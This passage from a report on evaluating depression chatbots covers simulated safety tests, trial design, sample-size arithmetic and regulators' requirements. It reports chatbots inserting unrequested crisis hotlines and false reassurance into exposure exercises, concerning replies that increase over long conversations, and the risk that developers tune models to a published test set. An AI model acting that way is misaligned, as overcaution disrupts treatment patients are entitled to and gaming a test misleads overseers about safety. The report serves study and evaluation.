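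The judge agrees reasonably well with clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three Spring Health clinicians rated each of 90 conversations from an earlier version. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and their consensus. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reported clearly weaker agreement for the first prototype, whose judge matched individual clinicians on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the topic.

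But the judge still missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on which language model did the judging. The clinicians also disagreed with each other. In their most common disagreement, one rated a chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it as potentially very harmful.

The simulated users were less convincing than the judge, and their communication struck clinicians as only somewhat realistic. The developers had told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of that openness matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. This weakens the test for users who only hint at suicidal thoughts, whom a chatbot is most likely to miss.

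A perfect score on VERA-MH would show that a chatbot responds to simulated suicidal users as the scoring guide recommends, but not that depressed people recover or that fewer of them harm themselves. The test doesn't assess anything outside the text, such as a pop-up or a call from a human responder. Each conversation starts afresh, so the test can't detect dependence that builds over weeks. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune a model to the published list of simulated users or report only their best results.

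The nine-chatbot audit mentioned earlier covers more kinds of risk. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, combined five vulnerabilities, such as mania and OCD, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on every chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, so a test of single replies would have missed much of it. When the researchers rewrote the first seriously concerning reply, the chatbot behaved better for at least the next five turns.

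These results don't show how often real conversations go wrong, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the safeguards that a finished product might add. The models' behaviour was rated least concerning when the simulated users had OCD or wanted reassurance. That could mean chatbots handle reassurance well, or that a general rating of concern is less sensitive to harm from responses that seem kind.

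Some simulations also report symptoms. Suhas and colleagues cite one in which language models played the patients, and 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots led to psychological deterioration, measured partly with the PHQ-9. The models' answers may show which chatbot replies deserve a closer look, but they don't measure a change in depression because the models don't have depression.

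Tuning a chatbot to pass a safety test could make it a worse therapist. In the prolonged exposure scenarios, models inserted crisis hotlines into planned exercises and offered false reassurance, which Suhas and colleagues attribute to safety training. Developers therefore need to test both whether a chatbot responds safely and whether it delivers the treatment. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used artificial users and clinical experts to examine how well a chatbot delivered behavioural activation. Tests like these can rule out a bad system before a trial, but they can't replace the trial.

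### Outcomes and adherence in a trial

Before recruiting anyone to test a depression chatbot, researchers should publish which outcomes they will judge it by and when they will measure them. If they measure ten outcomes and choose among them afterwards, one may well look good by chance. A sensible choice is the PHQ-9 for symptoms and the WSAS for functioning, both at eight weeks. The researchers also have to say whether the chatbot must improve both scores or only one. If one is enough, each test needs a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.025 instead of 0.05.

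The researchers should also choose and justify the adherence measure in advance. For behavioural activation, they might define adherence as carrying out a planned activity on at least two days a week for six of the eight weeks. They would report adherence for everyone assigned to the chatbot, and could also plan to estimate the benefit to people who engage. High adherence would help explain the result but would not count as success.

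Tests of an AI care system should measure adherence and patient outcomes separately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* describes a trial outside mental health in which a chatbot improved patients' knowledge of blood pressure and their adherence, but not their blood pressure. If the researchers had measured only adherence, the chatbot would have seemed successful.

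### Choosing the comparison

The comparison group determines what question the trial answers.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Is offering the chatbot better than making people wait? | Whether attention and hope explain the benefit |
| Matched attention, such as equally long chats about everyday topics | Does the therapy add anything to a pleasant conversation? | Whether the chatbot beats existing treatments |
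| Workbook with the same exercises | Does the conversational format add anything? | Whether either format beats no treatment |
| General chatbot | Is the specialised product better than what people can already use? | Whether either chatbot beats no treatment |
| Human care | Can the chatbot do a therapist's job? | Whether the human care in the trial was any good |

Comparing a program with a waiting list makes almost any program look better than it is. It also tends to prevent a long-term comparison, because people on the list usually get the program when the wait ends. A waiting list is still a suitable comparison for a health service whose patients really would wait for months. For a company that charges for a specialised chatbot, the most useful comparison is probably with a free general one, which few trials have tested.

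A trial comparing an AI system with human care is usually a non-inferiority trial, so researchers must decide in advance how much worse the system's outcomes can be and still count as non-inferior. A margin of three PHQ-9 points would be too wide, since patients notice a change of about two.

### Following everyone, including people who leave

Researchers should collect phone numbers and email addresses at the start and send questionnaires outside the app. They can pay participants for completing the questionnaires, whether or not they use the chatbot, as in the Limbic Care trial. Someone who quits in the first week then still counts in their assigned group, as an intention-to-treat analysis requires.

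Follow-up should continue after access ends, because a trial that stops at eight weeks would miss any later loss of benefit. People who have learned a skill should keep most of the benefit without the chatbot, but scores may slip back among those who only came to rely on it for comfort. Suhas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials with 3,477 participants, which found small short-term benefits of 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, but no substantial effect on either at three months' follow-up.

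### How many people a trial needs

Those short-term benefits suggest planning for a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. On the PHQ-9 that is one point, if scores have a standard deviation of five. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²*

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a difference of 0.2, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.04, or 392 people in each group. If researchers expect a fifth of participants not to answer the final questionnaire, they need to recruit about 490 per group. Adjusting for initial scores can reduce the number needed, by about a quarter if initial and final scores have a correlation of 0.5.

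Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect quadruples the sample required, so detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires almost 1,600 people per group. By the same formula, the Australian trial of reminder emails, with about 100 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting rare harms requires still larger trials. For a rise in serious harm from 1% to 2% of users, each group would have to include about 2,300 people.

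### Testing single features

A trial of a whole chatbot can't show which parts help. Factorial trials, like the one of IntelliCare's coaching and app suggestions, test several parts at once. Suppose a developer wants to test reminders and guided sessions with 800 participants. The developer randomly gives 200 people both features, 200 only reminders, 200 only guided sessions and 200 neither. Comparing the 400 people with reminders to the 400 without gives the effect of reminders. Regrouping the same 800 people by whether they had guided sessions gives the effect of those sessions. Testing each feature in a separate trial of the same size would take 1,600 people.

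The saving does not extend to detecting interactions between components. Reminders might help only people who have guided sessions to return to, and the average effect would then understate the benefit for those people and overstate it for everyone else. Detecting such an interaction reliably takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

A micro-randomised trial randomises each person many times. Every evening for six weeks, for example, an app could randomise whether it prompts each user to plan an activity for the next day. With 100 users, that makes 4,200 randomisations. Researchers compare what people did after evenings with and without a prompt. They can also check whether prompts work better at weekends, or stop working by the fourth week.

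A micro-randomised trial suits effects that appear and fade quickly. By the end, everyone has received about 21 prompts, so nobody can tell whether the prompts lowered PHQ-9 scores. Used alone, this design could just help a developer find the prompts that people respond to most. It would be better to use it to choose the timing of prompts, then randomly assign people to receive prompts or not for the whole course and compare their symptoms.

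### Counting people who get worse

An average can hide people who deteriorate, so a trial should also count them. The difficulty is that scores vary even when nothing has changed, because people interpret questions differently from one day to the next. Researchers therefore use a reliable change threshold, the smallest change that measurement error alone would seldom produce:

*threshold = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)*

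Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently a scale measures the same person. With a standard deviation (SD) of 5 and reliability of 0.84, the typical error in one score is 5 × √0.16, or 2 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so its typical error is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.5 points, and measurement error alone would produce a change smaller than this 95% of the time. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a patient's score has to worsen by at least six points to pass this threshold.

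Even if nobody's depression changed, about 2.5% of people's scores would worsen by more than 5.5 points by chance. This is one more reason to compare the groups. Suppose 30 of 400 chatbot users get reliably worse, against 18 of 400 in the comparison group. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 6.3. That would justify concern and a larger study, but it would not prove harm.

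The six-point threshold also misses some people who get worse. A patient who starts at 22 out of 27 can't score six points higher, so the most severely depressed patients can never count as deteriorating. Others may feel worse after a rise of only two or three points. Researchers should also count self-harm, hospital admissions and emergency visits, and ask everyone directly whether they feel worse. They should report how many people in each group they could not reach.

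### Outcome checks after release

People who use a product after its release may be sicker than trial participants and may get less encouragement. A developer could check how they are doing by surveying a random sample of everyone who starts, including those who have since deleted the app. If 10,000 people start in a month, the developer might contact 400 of them six weeks later by text message and phone. About 320 replies would be enough to estimate their average PHQ-9 change to within about half a point. An in-app questionnaire might get 3,000 replies, but it would miss most of the people who have left.

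The sample shows how users are doing but not how they would have done otherwise. To measure the effect of a new feature, the company can release it to a randomly chosen half of new users and sample both halves.

The system should also check each patient's progress. If someone's PHQ-9 score has barely fallen after four weeks, or has risen by six points, it should alert someone who can change the treatment. Research on human therapists suggests how much this might help. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration, and deterioration* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies in which therapists received regular reports on patients' progress. Feedback improved symptoms by an extra 0.15 standard deviations on average, and by 0.17 among patients who were not improving as expected.

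*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) tested alerts that tell therapists when a patient is not on track, in a trial with 2,233 patients in English NHS services. Among patients who were not on track, those whose therapists received feedback finished with depression scores 0.23 standard deviations lower, or about one PHQ-9 point, and anxiety scores 0.19 standard deviations lower. But PROMDEP, a trial with 529 patients in British general practice, found no clear difference in depression after 12 weeks when doctors and nurses monitored patients with the PHQ-9.

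Feedback seems to help a little, probably because clinicians use it to change a patient's care. An automated system with no clinician would need a planned response, such as offering a different exercise, arranging a call or referring the patient elsewhere. That response may not work as well as a therapist's, and developers could test this by randomising which response each patient gets.

### Model updates and features that only raise use

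A change to the underlying model can alter every conversation, even if the exercises stay the same. Before releasing an update, a developer can rerun the simulated safety tests, adding simulated users that it has never published or trained on. It can then give the update to a random share of users while the rest keep the old version, and compare symptoms and deterioration before switching everyone over. If the two versions work equally well, about 400 responses from each group would usually be enough to rule out that the update worsens PHQ-9 scores by one point.

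The developer should also decide in advance when to remove a feature that raises use but not outcomes. Suppose the developer considers half a PHQ-9 point the smallest benefit worth having. It tests a daily streak counter and finds that sessions rise by 30%, while symptoms improve by an extra 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.4. The whole interval is below half a point, so the developer should remove the counter. If the interval ran from −0.6 to 0.8, the benefit could still exceed half a point, and the developer should keep testing.

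Some features are worth keeping even if they don't improve average symptoms. A text-to-speech option, for example, might make the program usable for someone who struggles to read. The company could keep it for that reason, without advertising it as better treatment. The company should promptly remove a feature that makes patients worse, so the plan should include early checks for harm. It should also state how many checks there will be, because checking every day with an ordinary significance test would eventually produce a false alarm.

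### What regulators and assessors ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to treat psychiatric conditions. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. The FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

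FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the relationship between engagement, adherence, symptoms and outcomes "may not be well understood" and that developers should characterise it. The committee's advice fits the trial evidence well, though it doesn't bind the agency. The committee also wanted outcome measures suited to the condition, participants like those who would use the device, and analyses that covered adverse events. It thought waiting lists might not be ideal comparisons. For chatbots that diagnose and treat people without a clinician, it wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators.

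The committee discussed monitoring and limiting screen time, and wanted labels to warn about overuse. It therefore saw heavy use as a possible risk as well as a sign of interest. The committee also suggested that after release, developers could track symptoms alongside engagement and adherence.

FDA has since moved towards collecting more evidence after release. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot that covers behavioural health among other areas and lets selected companies supply some digital devices before full authorisation if they collect data on patient outcomes. But many chatbots stay outside these rules because FDA's policy on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, exempts low-risk software marketed only for things like relaxation or everyday stress. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the committee that this distinction is flawed, because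 vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), one of two bodies that share this work in Britain, decides whether software may be sold as a medical device. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, this depends on whether the product has a medical purpose and how much its software does beyond presenting information. Since June 2025, makers of devices sold in Great Britain have also needed a plan for monitoring them after release, and must report serious incidents to the MHRA, usually within 15 days. This monitoring can reveal a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but it will probably miss one that is pleasant to use and ineffective, because a patient's failure to improve does not count as an incident.

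The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments are worth using, so it is more concerned with benefit. Under its evidence standards for digital health technologies, NICE asks for evidence that a product is effective and that its benefits appear in practice, along with a plan for tracking use and performance over time. In 2023 NICE allowed NHS talking therapy services to use several digital programs for depression and anxiety while their makers gathered more evidence. These were structured programs with support from a clinician, so the decision provides little evidence about a chatbot that works alone.

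Other rules in force since the start of 2026 have different requirements. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report how often they refer users to crisis services. It doesn't require evidence that users' mental health improves. Germany's ordinance on health apps requires symptom questionnaires but not a comparison group. Of all these, the FDA committee's advice and NICE's standards come closest to calling for evidence that a system helps people more than the alternatives.

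### Developers' objections

Developers object that trials cost too much, especially for small companies. At the FDA meeting, the founder of one small firm described the financial hurdles of bringing a product to market, and the head of another complained of long regulatory cycles and uncertain payment. The worry is reasonable, because patients may lose useful products if only rich companies can afford to gather evidence. Woebot, one of the first therapy chatbots, closed its app in 2025, and *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* links the closure partly to regulatory uncertainty.

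Some of the evidence is cheap to collect. A safety test costs a few hundred dollars, questionnaires cost little to send, and researchers can recruit participants online, as the Limbic Care trial did. The evidence required can also depend on the risk. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* proposes light supervision for education and between-session homework, and continuous human involvement for crises and severe illness, though nobody has tested this scheme. A company that can't afford a trial can still sell a journal or a breathing exercise, as long as it doesn't claim that the product treats depression.

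Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, told the committee that well-designed wellness chatbots can offer real benefits at low risk and should not face overly prescriptive new rules. Delaying such chatbots has a downside, because many people who would use one have no therapist. The size of that downside depends on how well the chatbot works, but the two published studies of Ash had no comparison group.

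A stronger objection is that trials are too slow. One with six months of follow-up may take two years, and by then the company will have replaced the model. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses a possible shortcut, a variant of the surrogate index that researchers fix before the trial starts. Like the original index, it can fail if the treatment affects the outcome in ways the early measures don't capture. For now, a developer in a hurry would do better to compare PHQ-9 scores at six weeks, release the product cautiously, and keep following the same people.

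Frequent updates create the hardest problem, which both developers and critics of the industry raise. Zuckerman told the committee that a constantly changing system is nearly impossible to evaluate, particularly for an understaffed agency. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that companies should have to address changes in a model's behaviour before approval, because regulators tend to approve first and look for problems later.

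FDA already has a partial answer, called a predetermined change control plan. The company describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. For a chatbot, the plan could allow new wording for an exercise after a safety test, but require a randomised comparison of symptoms before the company replaces the model. Two speakers from MIT also asked FDA to require technical access for independent researchers, who could then rerun the tests after each update. If a company can't say which version its patients used, or what changed between versions, it can't use the results of an old trial as evidence for the current version.
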